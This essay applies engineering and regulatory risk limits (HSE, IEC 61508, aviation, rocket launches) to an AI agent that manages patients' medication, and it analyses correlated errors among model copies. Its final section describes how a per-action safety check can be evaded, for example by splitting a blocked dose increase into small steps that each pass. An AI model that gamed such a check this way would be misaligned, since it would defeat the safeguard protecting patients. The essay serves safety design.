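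Several automatic checks can together be much more reliable than any one of them. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* with a car that has three kinds of sensor and brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 trial encounters, the sensors missed the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. From these results they estimated miss rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The first estimate is above zero because a sensor that has never failed in 1,000 trials might still fail in the next. If the sensors fail independently, the car fails to brake about 1.1 times in 100,000. The medication agent's operator could have three programs vote on each dose in the same way, but the calculation would greatly underestimate how often the vote fails if all three ran on the same model and missed the same errors.

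The product also limits a developer's choices. Once p and k are set for the medication agent, its developer can choose either how accurate to make the agent or how strong to make the safeguards, and that choice determines the other. Campos and colleagues describe a similar relationship between the risk a company tolerates, a measured sign of danger in its model, and the strength of its safeguards, in which any two determine the third.

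### Equal division and division by need

Equal division gives a reminder to take a vitamin the same limit as a change in the dose of a dangerous drug. Suppose that 73 of the 7,300 actions a year are changes to such doses, and that 1 wrong change in 10 would kill. The other 7,227 are routine, and 1 wrong routine action in 100,000 would kill. On average, about 1 wrong action in 1,000 still kills, as before. Assume again that there are no safeguards.

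If the developer divides the share equally among all actions, each may carry a risk of 1.4 in a billion. A routine action may then be wrong 1 time in 7,300, or about once per patient per year, but a dose change may be wrong only 1 time in 73 million. A million patients have 73 million dose changes a year, so the whole health service could make only one wrong dose change a year. Routine actions would use 99% of the share because there are so many of them.

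Division by need reverses this and gives 99% of the share to the dose changes. Each dose change may then carry a risk of 1.4 in 10 million, and each routine action a risk of 1.4 in 100 billion. The permitted error rate is about 1.4 in a million for both kinds of action, because each action's share is roughly proportional to how deadly an error would be.

| Division of the share | Limit per routine action | Routine actions that may be wrong | Limit per dose change | Dose changes that may be wrong |
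|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per action | 1.4 in a billion | 1 in 7,300 | 1.4 in a billion | 1 in 73 million |
| By need | 1.4 in 100 billion | 1 in 720,000 | 1.4 in 10 million | 1 in 740,000 |
| Half to each group | 0.7 in a billion | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7 in 10 million | 1 in 1.5 million |

All three divisions give the patient the same yearly risk, so the choice between them is mostly about cost. If a tenfold cut in the error rate costs the same for either group, the last row costs the least. The total cost then falls as the product of the two error rates rises, and that product is highest when each group gets half of the share. In practice the costs would differ. Reminders might be easy to get right with ordinary software, which would be a reason to leave more of the share for dose changes.

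A drawback of unequal limits is that somebody has to sort the actions into groups. Under division by need, a dose change is allowed about 10,000 times the risk of a routine action, so a developer that wanted a looser check could label more actions as dose changes. The regulator could prevent this by fixing the total risk allowed for each group, so that every extra action labelled as a dose change reduces the limit for the other dose changes.

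### Safety integrity levels

Engineers have long made similar conversions for electronic safety systems. The international standard IEC 61508 grades these systems by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. Each level corresponds to a range of failure probabilities.

In *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, Brown (2000) explains the calculation for a system that rarely has to act, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. The engineer estimates how often the accident would happen without the system and decides how often it would be tolerable. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the highest acceptable probability that the system fails when needed. If a vessel would burst once in 10 years without protection, and a burst is tolerable once in 50,000 years, the system may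 fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which places it at SIL 3.

| Level | Probability of failure each time it is needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

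The middle column applies to systems that have to act no more than about once a year, and the last column to those that act more often or continuously. The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, close to the 8,760 hours in a year, so they roughly agree for a system that acts once a year.

The medication agent acts 20 times a day, so it belongs in the last column. Its share of 1 in 100,000 a year is about 1.1 in a billion per hour for each patient. If every wrong action killed the patient, the agent would have to meet the strictest end of SIL 4. Its limit would be just above 1 in a billion per hour, the lowest failure rate that HSE allows anyone to claim. If 1 wrong action in 1,000 kills, the agent may make about 1.1 wrong actions per million hours for each patient, which requires only SIL 1.

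The limits on dose changes are stricter. Under division by need, the agent may make about 1.1 wrong dose changes per 100 million hours, which falls within SIL 3. Under equal division, it may make only 1.1 per 10 billion hours, about a ninth of the lowest rate HSE accepts. This is a strong argument against equal division for an agent whose actions differ so much in danger, unless safeguards catch most wrong dose changes.

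Even SIL 1 requires a lower failure rate than HSE lets an operator claim for a control system that isn't treated as safety-related. The lowest rate an operator can claim for such a system is 1 dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. At that rate, the medication agent would take a wrong action about once every 11 years per patient, and the yearly risk of death would be almost 9 in 100,000, nearly the whole limit for a member of the public.

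Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, think a nursing robot that gives out medicine would "surely" need one of these levels. They also argue that part of the permitted failure rate has to cover the AI model's own errors. Engineers normally treat ordinary software as deterministic and try to remove its faults during development, so they reserve the permitted rate for random failures, such as a broken component. A learned model will make some errors even when nothing has broken. The medication agent's share would have to cover both kinds of failure, which leaves less than 1.4 in a billion per action for the model's own mistakes.

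IEC 61508 advises against AI at SIL 2 and above, which seems to rule out letting the agent change doses. Braband and Schäbe argue that this advice applies to AI that corrects faults in a control system, not to AI that does the controlling. They would accept AI as the controller if its behaviour were statistically predictable.

A rate per hour is convenient for frequent actions because nobody needs to count them. But an agent can't use it to decide whether to take its next action without knowing how many actions are taken each hour. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, converted an hourly rate into a rate per action for image recognition. The loosest aviation grade with a numerical rate corresponds to about one failure in 1,000 hours. A program that classifies ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so to meet that grade it could get only about 3 in 100 million wrong. The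 best programs in 2020 got more than 1 in 100 wrong. Lohn adds that the grades apply to a whole system or function, which can be more reliable than its parts if it has independent backups.

### Where one in a billion flight-hours comes from

The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours comes from dividing an overall target equally. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took the limit from British rules that grew out of the certification of Concorde. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), British officials in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of these to failures of the aircraft's systems, so they set a target of one per 10 million flight-hours for all such failures together.

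To find out whether an aircraft met this target, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, which the officials considered impractical. They instead assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of system failure that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal part:

1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight-hour

The 100 was never a count. An aircraft with 300 such failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, would exceed the original target threefold.

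Expressed as a yearly risk, the original target is similar to the medication agent's share. If every catastrophic failure killed everyone on board, a passenger who flew 100 hours a year would face a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 from failures of the aircraft's systems.

The FAA doesn't treat the figure as a goal for the accident rate, and it doesn't consider meeting the figure enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. It also keeps a separate rule from the Concorde era that no single failure, however improbable, should be able to cause a catastrophe. This rule protects passengers when a probability estimate is wrong.

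A similar rule for the medication agent could require that no single wrong action can kill unless a safeguard also fails. This would require a second check on every change to a dangerous dose. At ten seconds each, the health service's roughly 200,000 daily checks would take about 70 pharmacists rather than 7,000. Ten seconds may be too short for a difficult case, but even at a minute each, the checks would take only about 420 pharmacists.

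### Rocket launches: a limit per launch and per year

The Australian Space Agency's *Flight Safety Code* (2019) allows rocket launches to expose any one member of the public to a casualty risk of at most 1 in a million per launch and 1 in 100,000 per year. A launch company that always ran at the per-launch limit would reach the yearly limit after ten launches.

The Agency explains that this doesn't cap the number of launches at ten. If each launch on a given flight path carried a risk of 2 in 10 million, the company could make fifty a year. The number of permitted launches depends on their actual risk, so the Agency doesn't need to predict it when it sets the limit per launch.

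The limit per launch reflects a choice about how much of a year's risk one event may use. The first version of the code (Federal Register of Legislation, 2001) was ten times stricter, allowing at most a 1 in 10 million chance per launch of an injury that needs hospital care. The Australian Space Agency (2025) has since consulted on another revision, but its summary of the changes didn't mention the individual limits.

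The medication agent could use the same pair of limits. Its regulator might allow up to 1 in 10 million for any one action and 1 in 100,000 for the year. A patient could have 100 actions at the maximum risk, or thousands of much safer ones. This would suit a patient who needs a few risky dose changes and many harmless reminders, and nobody would have to sort the actions into groups beforehand. But meeting the limit per action would no longer guarantee meeting the yearly one. If all 7,300 actions ran at 1 in 10 million, the yearly risk would be about 73 in 100,000, so the operator would have to keep a running total of each patient's risk. A launch regulator can keep such a total easily because launches are few and each one needs a permit.

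### A known number, a stable agent and an agreed count

Dividing the share by N works only if N is known in advance. The medication agent's 20 actions a day might be an average, and a very sick patient might need 60. At a risk of 1.4 in a billion per action, that patient's yearly risk would be 3 in 100,000, three times the share. The operator could instead set the limit for patients who need 60 actions a day, at about 0.5 in a billion, but this would be needlessly strict for everyone else. It could also stop each copy after 7,300 actions, but the sickest patients would then lose their agent after about four months.

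Engineers in the chemical industry faced a related problem when they couldn't be sure they had found every hazard. *The Quantitative Measurement of Process Safety*, by Gibson of the chemical company ICI, measures risk in deaths per 100 million hours of exposure, which is about as many hours as 1,000 people work in their careers. It proposes a target of 2 for all the hazards of a process together if the engineers have identified them all. If they haven't, no single hazard should exceed 0.4, so that five hazards at that level would total 2. For someone who works 2,500 hours a year, 0.4 is a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. A developer that is unsure of N could similarly choose a stricter limit per action, although it would still need some idea of how large N might become.

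The division also assumes that the agent's error rate stays the same all year. Suppose the medication agent runs exactly at its limit until the end of June, when its developer installs an update that doubles the risk of each action. The patient's risk for the year is then 1.5 in 100,000. The developer would have to assess the new version before installing it, and proving an error rate this low is difficult even for an agent that never changes.

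Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects more fundamentally to failure rates of this kind. Such rates come from hardware, where components break at random and engineers can measure how often. Software fails systematically, because a flaw in its design produces an error whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Khlaaf argues that treating these failures as random is technically infeasible and distracts from the design flaws that cause them.

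The objection is correct for average error rates, which can be low even if the medication agent always misreads the label of one rare drug. But a per-action limit can make sense if p is the risk to a particular patient in that patient's circumstances, as an individual limit requires. The developer would then have to know in which circumstances the agent is reliable. Khlaaf recommends defining these in advance, as makers of automated cars do when they specify the roads and weather in which a car may drive itself. The medication agent could have a list of drugs and conditions it may handle, and pass everything else to a doctor.

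Finally, the developer and the regulator need to count actions in the same way. An order for three drugs could be one action or three. Either count works if N and the limit both use it. But if the developer calculates the limit for whole orders and the agent applies it to each drug, the patient may face up to three times the intended risk.

Some deaths result from a failure to act. If the agent fails to reorder a patient's insulin and the patient dies, the death counts against the yearly share, but the risk didn't come from any action. The operator would have to set aside part of the share for omissions. Reserving a fifth would lower the limit for each action from 1.4 to 1.1 in a billion.

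## Copies of an agent and the people they reach

The medication agent's per-action limit of 1.4 in a billion is a patient's share divided by 7,300, the number of actions that can affect that patient in a year. The health service runs a million copies, which together take 7.3 billion actions a year, but the calculation does not use this total. A copy that serves somebody else adds nothing to a given patient's risk, so the limit would be the same if the service had only one patient.

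### Counting the actions that reach one person

Suppose the developer divided the share by all 7.3 billion actions anyway:

1/100,000 ÷ 7,300,000,000 ≈ 1.4 in a quadrillion

This is a million times stricter than the share requires. At that rate, the agent would kill about one patient across the whole service every 100,000 years. The developer would have turned a limit on the chance that a given patient dies into a limit on the chance that any patient dies. A regulator might want the second kind of limit, but it would need a separate argument for the figure it chose, because HSE derived its figures from the risks that individuals tolerate.

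Stanley and colleagues describe engineers who mistakenly tighten an individual limit because an accident could affect more people. A related error is to compare the risk to a group with an individual limit. Either error can make a company pay for protection it doesn't need. In some studies of minor accidents, wrong targets combined with other errors led to a requirement for safety integrity level (SIL) 3.

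The opposite mistake is to count only one copy's actions when several copies act on the same person. Suppose a patient has one copy at the family doctor's surgery, one at a hospital clinic and one at a care home, each taking 20 actions a day. The limit for each action falls from 1.4 in a billion to a third of that, as it would for a very sick patient with a single copy taking 60 actions a day. Three copies may be more dangerous than that single copy, because each has to find out what the other two have done before it can assess its next step.

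Copies can also harm people they don't serve. When a copy sends an instruction for the wrong patient, it puts another copy's patient at risk. This changes the calculation only if the misdirected instructions are spread unevenly, since otherwise each patient receives as many as their own copy sends to others. The spread probably would be uneven, because a patient with a common name and the same date of birth as several others would receive more than most.

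A regulator checking an operator's count would find few published figures to compare it with. Salesforce (2025) measured the use of Agentforce, its platform for business agents, at more than 3.2 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. That would be 3.2 billion actions if each took 1,000 tokens, but only 32 million if each took 100,000. Neither figure would show how many actions affected any one person.

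The number of agents is an equally poor guide. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, reports that DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, with people responsible for the final analysis. He adds that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves and deserve some scepticism. If a prescription went through a chain that long, most of the agents would only pass text to the next one, and the patient's risk would depend on the instructions that left the chain.

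### The most exposed patient

For an accident that could kill any of several people, Stanley and colleagues calculate individual risk as follows:

individual risk = deaths per accident × accidents per year ÷ number of people who share the risk

If an accident would kill whichever of six operators was on shift, each operator bears a sixth of the risk. If the medication agent is expected to cause ten deaths a year among a million patients, each patient's annual risk is 1 in 100,000.

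The result is an average over everyone who shares the risk, so it depends on which people the analyst groups together. In another of their examples, an accident kills six operators and four maintenance technicians. Each technician is at greater risk from this accident, because the four deaths are spread over only eight technicians, while the six are spread over 30 operators in five shift teams. If the accident happened once in 10,000 years, a technician's yearly risk would be 1 in 20,000 and an operator's 1 in 50,000. An average over all 38 people would be 1 in 38,000, which understates the technicians' risk by almost half. Even so, the operators may face more danger overall, because they are exposed to more hazards across the site.

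An average could also hide the greater exposure of the medication agent's heavy users. Suppose 20 actions a day is the average per patient, but the agent adjusts the drug pumps of 50,000 patients all day. Each action carries a risk of 1.4 in a billion.

| Patients | Actions per patient per day | Expected deaths a year | Yearly risk to each patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950,000 without a pump | 15 | 7.1 | 0.75 in 100,000 |
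| 50,000 with a pump | 115 | 2.9 | 5.75 in 100,000 |
| All 1 million | 20 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |

An auditor who saw only the last row would conclude that the agent was exactly at its share, although 50,000 people were at nearly six times the share. The true gap would probably be wider, because people with drug pumps tend to be sicker and take more dangerous drugs. The operator could prevent the auditor's mistake by reporting how the risk is spread, as HSE did for the neighbours of a nuclear station. HSE reported that most of them were at about 1 in a million, some were near the benchmark of 1 in 100,000, and "a handful" could be a little above it.

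Analysts also apply an occupancy factor, the fraction of time a person spends where the accident could reach them. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year is on site for about 23% of the year. The equivalent for the medication agent is the fraction of the year that a patient relies on it. A patient who uses it for three months after an operation is exposed to about 1,825 actions and bears a quarter of the yearly risk. The developer could argue for a limit four times looser for such patients, but that would be too loose for anyone who had a second operation in the same year.

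Occupancy affects group risk differently from individual risk, and Stanley and colleagues list confusing the two as another common mistake. Suppose a faulty update affects only dose changes and the operator removes it after one day. A patient with 73 dose changes a year has about a 1 in 5 chance of having one that day, so the calculation of individual risk can include a factor of 0.2. About 200,000 of the million patients will have a dose change that day, so the chance that at least one does is practically 1. For the group, the factor of 0.2 reduces the number of people in danger but not the chance of an accident.

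### Ten deaths or ten thousand

If the medication agent ran exactly at its share, it would cause an average of ten deaths a year. If each death came from a separate error, the total wouldn't vary much from year to year, and more than 20 patients would die in only about one year in 600.

Now suppose that the agent makes no separate fatal errors but has one fault that all the copies share. For example, they might all misread doses if the national drug database switched from milligrams to micrograms. The fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of striking in any year, and when it strikes, it kills 1 patient in 100. The yearly risk to each patient is:

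1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

The agent is still exactly at its share, but when the fault strikes, 10,000 people die together.

| | Separate errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk to each patient | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 10 |
| Deaths in a typical year | About 10 | 0 |
| Deaths in a year so bad that it comes once in 1,000 | About 21 | 10,000 |

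Individual risk and expected deaths are the same in both cases, so to distinguish them a regulator has to look at how often accidents of a given size happen.

Britain has a guide figure for this. According to Stanley and colleagues, HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it happens more than once in 5,000 years. The shared fault would happen five times as often as that and kill 200 times as many people. HSE extended the figure to other sizes of accident in its guidance for chemical sites by keeping the product of deaths and yearly frequency constant. On a graph of frequency against deaths with logarithmic scales, known as an F-N curve, this gives a straight line with a slope of −1. The constant is:

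50 × 1/5,000 = 1/100

Extending the line to 10,000 deaths, ten times further than HSE drew it, gives a highest tolerable frequency of once in a million years, and the shared fault is 1,000 times more frequent than that.

However, the separate errors exceed the same line by the same factor, because the line permits a single death once in 100 years and the agent causes ten a year. A slope of −1 gives every death equal weight, however many people die at once. HSE also used a measure that gave extra weight to large accidents, but came to prefer expected deaths in its guidance after research cast doubt on the weighting. The line was also drawn for a single chemical site, so a looser one might be appropriate for a service that treats a million people and presumably saves some of them.

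A regulator that considers the shared fault worse than ten separate deaths a year therefore needs a reason, and there are some good ones. If ten thousand people died at once, hospitals would face far more poisonings than they could treat, so some patients would die who would have survived if they had been the only one poisoned. Many other people might stop trusting the agent and miss drugs they need. Separate deaths also give the operator something to investigate every year, whereas the shared fault might cause no deaths until the day it killed thousands.

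In 1992, HSE made its own comparisons with other disasters. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the yearly chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000. At Canvey Island, a cluster of oil and chemical plants on the Thames, improvements had reduced the yearly chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000. From these cases, HSE took 1 in 1,000 a year as perhaps the highest tolerable chance of a major accident from a hazard society has little choice but to accept. It thought society might reasonably demand a lower chance where it does have a choice. The yearly chance of the medication agent's shared fault is exactly 1 in 1,000, and a health service can choose whether to use the agent, so a lower limit might be reasonable.

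Even a clear breach of the line might have had no legal effect. The policy in HSE's chemical guidance was not to enforce reductions in risks that were "purely societally based". An AI regulator that copied both the British limits and this policy could require the operator to protect each patient but couldn't require it to prevent the 10,000 deaths.

### Common-cause failure

In engineering, a common-cause failure is when several components fail at once for the same reason. HSE illustrates it with the pumps that cool a nuclear reactor after it shuts down. If one emergency pumping system isn't reliable enough, an assessor may insist on redundancy, meaning a second system. But a power cut could disable both, so the assessor may also require diversity, with one system running on electricity and the other on steam.

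The million copies of the medication agent lack such diversity because they all use the same model, instructions, surrounding software and databases. An error in any of these can affect every copy.

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to put a number on this. As *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) explains, it splits each component's failure rate into two parts, one for independent failures and one for events that make the whole group fail. The beta factor is the group-failure part divided by the total rate. The model goes back to the reliability engineer Fleming, and the paper describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508.

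The same split can apply to a patient's risk of death. Suppose that 10% of the medication agent's share of 1 in 100,000 comes from shared faults, and that each of these kills 1 patient in 100, as before. A patient's risk from shared faults is then 1 in a million a year, so a shared fault occurs about once in 10,000 years. That is 100 times too frequent for HSE's extended line. Meeting the line would require a beta factor of 0.1%, so that shared faults caused only one in a thousand expected deaths.

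A beta factor also limits how much backup checks can reduce risk. Suppose two automatic checks each miss 1 wrong dose in 100. If they fail independently, both miss the same wrong dose 1 time in 10,000. With a beta factor of 10%, a shared cause makes both miss it 1 time in 1,000, and the pair misses about 1.1 wrong doses in 1,000 overall. A third or fourth check would barely lower this rate, because the shared cause would make those checks fail too.

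In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) applied this split to language-model agents. Three models read official web pages about nine chemicals and listed the hazard warnings, and a majority vote decided which warnings to keep. On chemicals with several warnings, the best model failed in none of 70 runs, the middle one in 7 of 69 and the worst in 30 of 70. The vote failed in 1 of 70. Voting protected the system against the worst model but was not clearly better than using the best one alone. The test covered only nine chemicals, so we can learn little from it about rare failures.

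The analysis also includes the program that counts the votes. If this program fails on 1 case in 1,000, the whole system fails at least that often, however many agents vote. The same applies to any system that supplies the agents with data. If a laboratory's system sends the medication agent a wrong kidney reading, three copies will all calculate a dose from it, and they may well agree.

### How often copies make the same mistake

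Recent measurements suggest that the errors made by copies of one model are not mostly independent. The copies still don't give identical answers, because the software usually picks each word partly at random.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports results from 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. If the two agents fail equally often, then when one fails, the other also fails about 95% of the time. Some of these joint failures could come from the handover, since the second agent works from what it receives. But giving the second agent a different model weakened the link between their failures, so the shared model must account for part of that link.

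Mistakes in longer tasks repeat too. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models try to fix 50 software bugs, five times each. GPT-5, since superseded, submitted a fix every time, but on 19 of the bugs all five fixes were wrong. Its wrong fixes for the same bug were far more alike than its fixes for unrelated bugs, which suggests it misread the problem the same way each time. For almost every bug, a model either succeeded in all five attempts or failed in all five. An operator who assumed that agreement between runs meant a fix was correct would have trusted many of the wrong ones.

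Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how little extra copies contribute. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small models to questions that call for a rough estimate of some quantity. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If r is this correlation, n copies are worth as much as the following number of independent ones:

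n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For 30 copies, this comes to 1.1, and the same formula gives only 1.1 even for a million copies. Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%. The reduction would have been at least 74% if the model's errors on each question had been independent and had no consistent direction.

The correlation arises because the model's answers to a given question tend to err in a particular direction. The copies' answers varied independently around that shared error. Three rounds of debate among the copies reduced their disagreement by 93% but didn't reduce the shared error. If copies of the medication agent reviewed one another's prescriptions, they might therefore reach agreement without becoming more accurate.

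### Using different models

A developer could have a different model check the agent's work or serve some of the patients. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, using a second model weakened the link between failures in all six comparisons, although choosing that model from a different company brought no further improvement. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) similarly found that, for programs written by AI, changing the model made shared failures less common, while changing the instructions or the programming language did little. Still, no combination of models was more reliable than the best model alone.

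But different models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The medication agent's developer would want both models to be as accurate as possible, but accurate models are more likely to make the same error when both are wrong.

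The pattern is even stronger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, and the best single model was right on about 90%, although for 98% of the questions at least one model was right. The same may happen in medicine when one wrong answer looks especially plausible.

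Software engineers faced the problem of shared faults long before language models. They hoped to avoid it by having separate teams each write a version of the same program, a method called N-version programming. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) reports that Knight and Leveson tested the method and found that separately written programs can fail together.

It would help to know in advance which models fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated this from 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts. They used file compression, since two texts that compress much better together than separately have patterns in common. After correcting for the mix of characters in the texts, they found that the least similar pairs of models shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the most similar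 pairs. The least similar pairs still shared more errors than chance would produce, and nobody has yet shown that picking models this way makes a system safer.

Comparing models in pairs can also be misleading about how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, but Chen also proves that the correlations between pairs can't determine this rate. If the medication agent relied on four models, its developer would need to measure how often all four made the same error.

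### How many patients a shared error reaches

These experiments gave every copy the same problem, but copies of the medication agent deal with different patients. A shared flaw harms only the patients whose circumstances trigger it, so the size of the accident depends on how many such patients the copies reach before somebody intervenes.

Suppose the model always misjudges the combination of two rare drugs. All the copies have the flaw, but patients start taking the combination one at a time over several years. The first few deaths could alert the operator, which could then correct every copy at once. The flaw becomes a disaster if it affects many patients on the same day, as it would if an update introduced it or someone changed a database's units overnight.

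The operator can limit the damage from updates by installing them in stages. If an update went first to 10,000 patients chosen at random, and the operator noticed the fault before continuing, it would kill about 100 people instead of 10,000 across the service. Each patient would have only a 1 in 100 chance of being in the first group, so the individual risk from bad updates would also fall by a factor of 100. If the same 10,000 patients always went first, their risk would stay at 1 in 100,000 while everyone else became much safer. They would then be the most exposed patients, but the average risk across all patients would not show this.

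Staging doesn't help when the trigger is external, such as the change to the drug database. The operator could divide the patients among ten different models, each serving 100,000 people. If the models failed independently, one of them would fail about every 100 years and kill 1,000 patients. The expected deaths and the individual risk would stay the same, but the largest likely accident would be a tenth of the size. Since different models share many errors, the improvement would be smaller in practice.

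### The family of reactors

HSE faced a version of this problem with nuclear power. A household might live near one reactor, but an accident at any reactor in the country would be a national disaster. HSE therefore said the risk that mattered was "the greater risk attaching to the whole family of plants".

In 1988 it proposed a limit for a whole programme of modern reactors. The programme would be just tolerable if it caused one considerable accident in 10,000 years. The limit for each reactor would therefore become stricter as reactors were added, from 1 in 200,000 a year in a programme of 20 to 1 in 400,000 a year in a programme of 40.

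By 1992 HSE had stepped back from this. It still wrote that there "clearly is some maximum" to the number of reactors the country could tolerate, but found that number difficult or impossible to specify. Nobody knew how risky future designs would be. The government would decide on new stations one at a time, and competing companies might propose them. The maximum also depended on how much benefit society saw in nuclear power. HSE concluded that it was better to limit the risk of a major accident at each plant and keep the total in mind.

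Some of this reasoning also applies to AI agents. Nobody knows how reliable next year's model will be, and a group limit has to take account of how many deaths the agent prevents. But a health service can create a million copies with a single contract instead of deciding on each one separately, so it can consider the whole group before it signs.

If reactors fail independently, doubling their number doubles the chance of an accident somewhere and leaves the size of each accident about the same. When all copies of an agent share a fault, doubling the number of patients doubles the deaths without changing the chance of an accident. A limit on each copy, like HSE's limit on each plant, would therefore miss the main danger. The closest equivalent of a plant is the model together with everything its copies share.

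HSE couldn't name a maximum number of reactors, but a regulator could calculate a maximum number of patients for one model if it knew the chance of a shared fault. Suppose again that the fault occurs once in 1,000 years and kills 1 patient in 100. HSE's line allows an accident of that frequency to kill up to ten people, so the model could serve at most 1,000 patients. To serve a million, the developer would have to make the fault a thousand times rarer, or the regulator would have to decide that the agent's benefits justify a line a thousand times looser.

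The regulator would also need to know which other agents use the model. If another company's agent used it to serve a different million patients, the same fault could kill 20,000 people. Neither operator's calculation would show this, because each would count only its own patients.

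## How small risks pass a check on each action

Suppose a program estimates the probability that each of the medication agent's actions will kill the patient, and allows the action if the estimate is below a limit. This keeps the patient's yearly risk within the share of 1 in 100,000 if the limit is 1.4 in a billion, the agent takes no more than 7,300 actions a year, and each estimate accounts for earlier actions. If one of these conditions fails, the program keeps approving actions as before, because it never calculates the total risk for the year.

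### A yearly threshold applied to single actions

An easy mistake is to apply an annual threshold to single actions. British regulators seek no further reduction in a risk below 1 in a million a year, so a developer might tell the agent to ignore any action with a risk below 1 in a million. If each action carries a risk of 1 in 10 million, every action passes the check. But a year of such actions, at the rate used in the comparison with rocket launches, carries a risk of about 73 in 100,000, roughly seven times the annual limit for a member of the public. About 730 of the million patients would die each year, and a reviewer would find no action in the log that failed the check.

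The developer has treated an annual limit as a limit on each action. A risk of 1 in a million a year, spread over 7,300 actions, is only about 1.4 in 10 billion per action. An exemption for actions with negligible risk would have to use that lower figure as its threshold.

Exemptions can also make an agent indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that this happens to people who follow rules that ignore any possibility whose probability is below some level. With an exemption at 1 in a million, the medication agent would have no reason to prefer a drug with a risk of 1 in a billion to an equally effective one with a risk of 9 in 10 million, which is 900 times as high. ALARP would require the safer drug if it cost about the same.

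### More actions than the limit assumed

An agent decides for itself how often to act, whereas a launch company needs a permit for each rocket. Suppose the pharmacy's system stops sending confirmations, and the medication agent responds by resending an order every minute. At 1,440 actions a day, it would reach 7,300 in just over five days. If each one carried the highest permitted risk, the patient would bear a year's risk in that time. The hundredth duplicate is probably also more dangerous than the first, since the pharmacy may have filled some of the earlier ones.

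Gradual growth in the number of actions is more likely. The developer sets the limit when the agent takes 20 actions a day. Over the next two years the health service adds sleep advice, blood-pressure checks and diet plans, and the agent comes to take 50 actions a day. No single action has become riskier, but the yearly risk that the check permits has risen to 2.5 in 100,000. An operator watching for a rise in refused actions would see nothing unusual.

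When the check blocks an action, the agent may try other ways to reach its goal, and each attempt that passes adds to the patient's risk.

### One action or several

Suppose that doubling a patient's dose of a sedative, from 5 to 10 milligrams, carries a risk of 1 in 100 million. This is about seven times the per-action limit, so the check blocks it. The agent then raises the dose by half a milligram, ten times in one afternoon. Each increase carries a risk of 1 in a billion, so it passes, but the patient ends up with the same dose and the same total risk.

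An agent could take small steps without intending to evade the check, because training that rewarded finished tasks could have taught it that small steps pass. Banning small steps would be a mistake, though, because they can give people time to notice harm. A doctor who raises a dose over ten weeks, for example, has time to notice that the patient is getting drowsy.

Merging actions has the opposite effect. If the agent sends a week's 140 instructions separately, each with a risk of 1 in a billion, they all pass. If it sends them in one message, the message has a risk of 1.4 in 10 million and fails the check.

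Barrington calls rules with this weakness "partition-sensitive". When a rule ignores small probabilities, its result depends on how someone divides up the situation. The developer and the regulator can agree on what counts as one action, but their agreement helps little if the agent can choose how to divide its work. A sum of risks is much harder to manipulate, because ten steps that each carry a risk of 1 in a billion add up to 1 in 100 million whether they count as one action or ten.

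### Scores too coarse to add

Many checks don't produce a probability. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) proposes a framework for AI agents in which a language model scores each action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as privacy, fairness and security. The action's overall score is a weighted average of these scores, multiplied by 100. In the paper's sample table, actions that score up to 30 are labeled "low" and approved automatically. Scores from 30 to 60 call for safeguards, and actions with higher scores go to a person.

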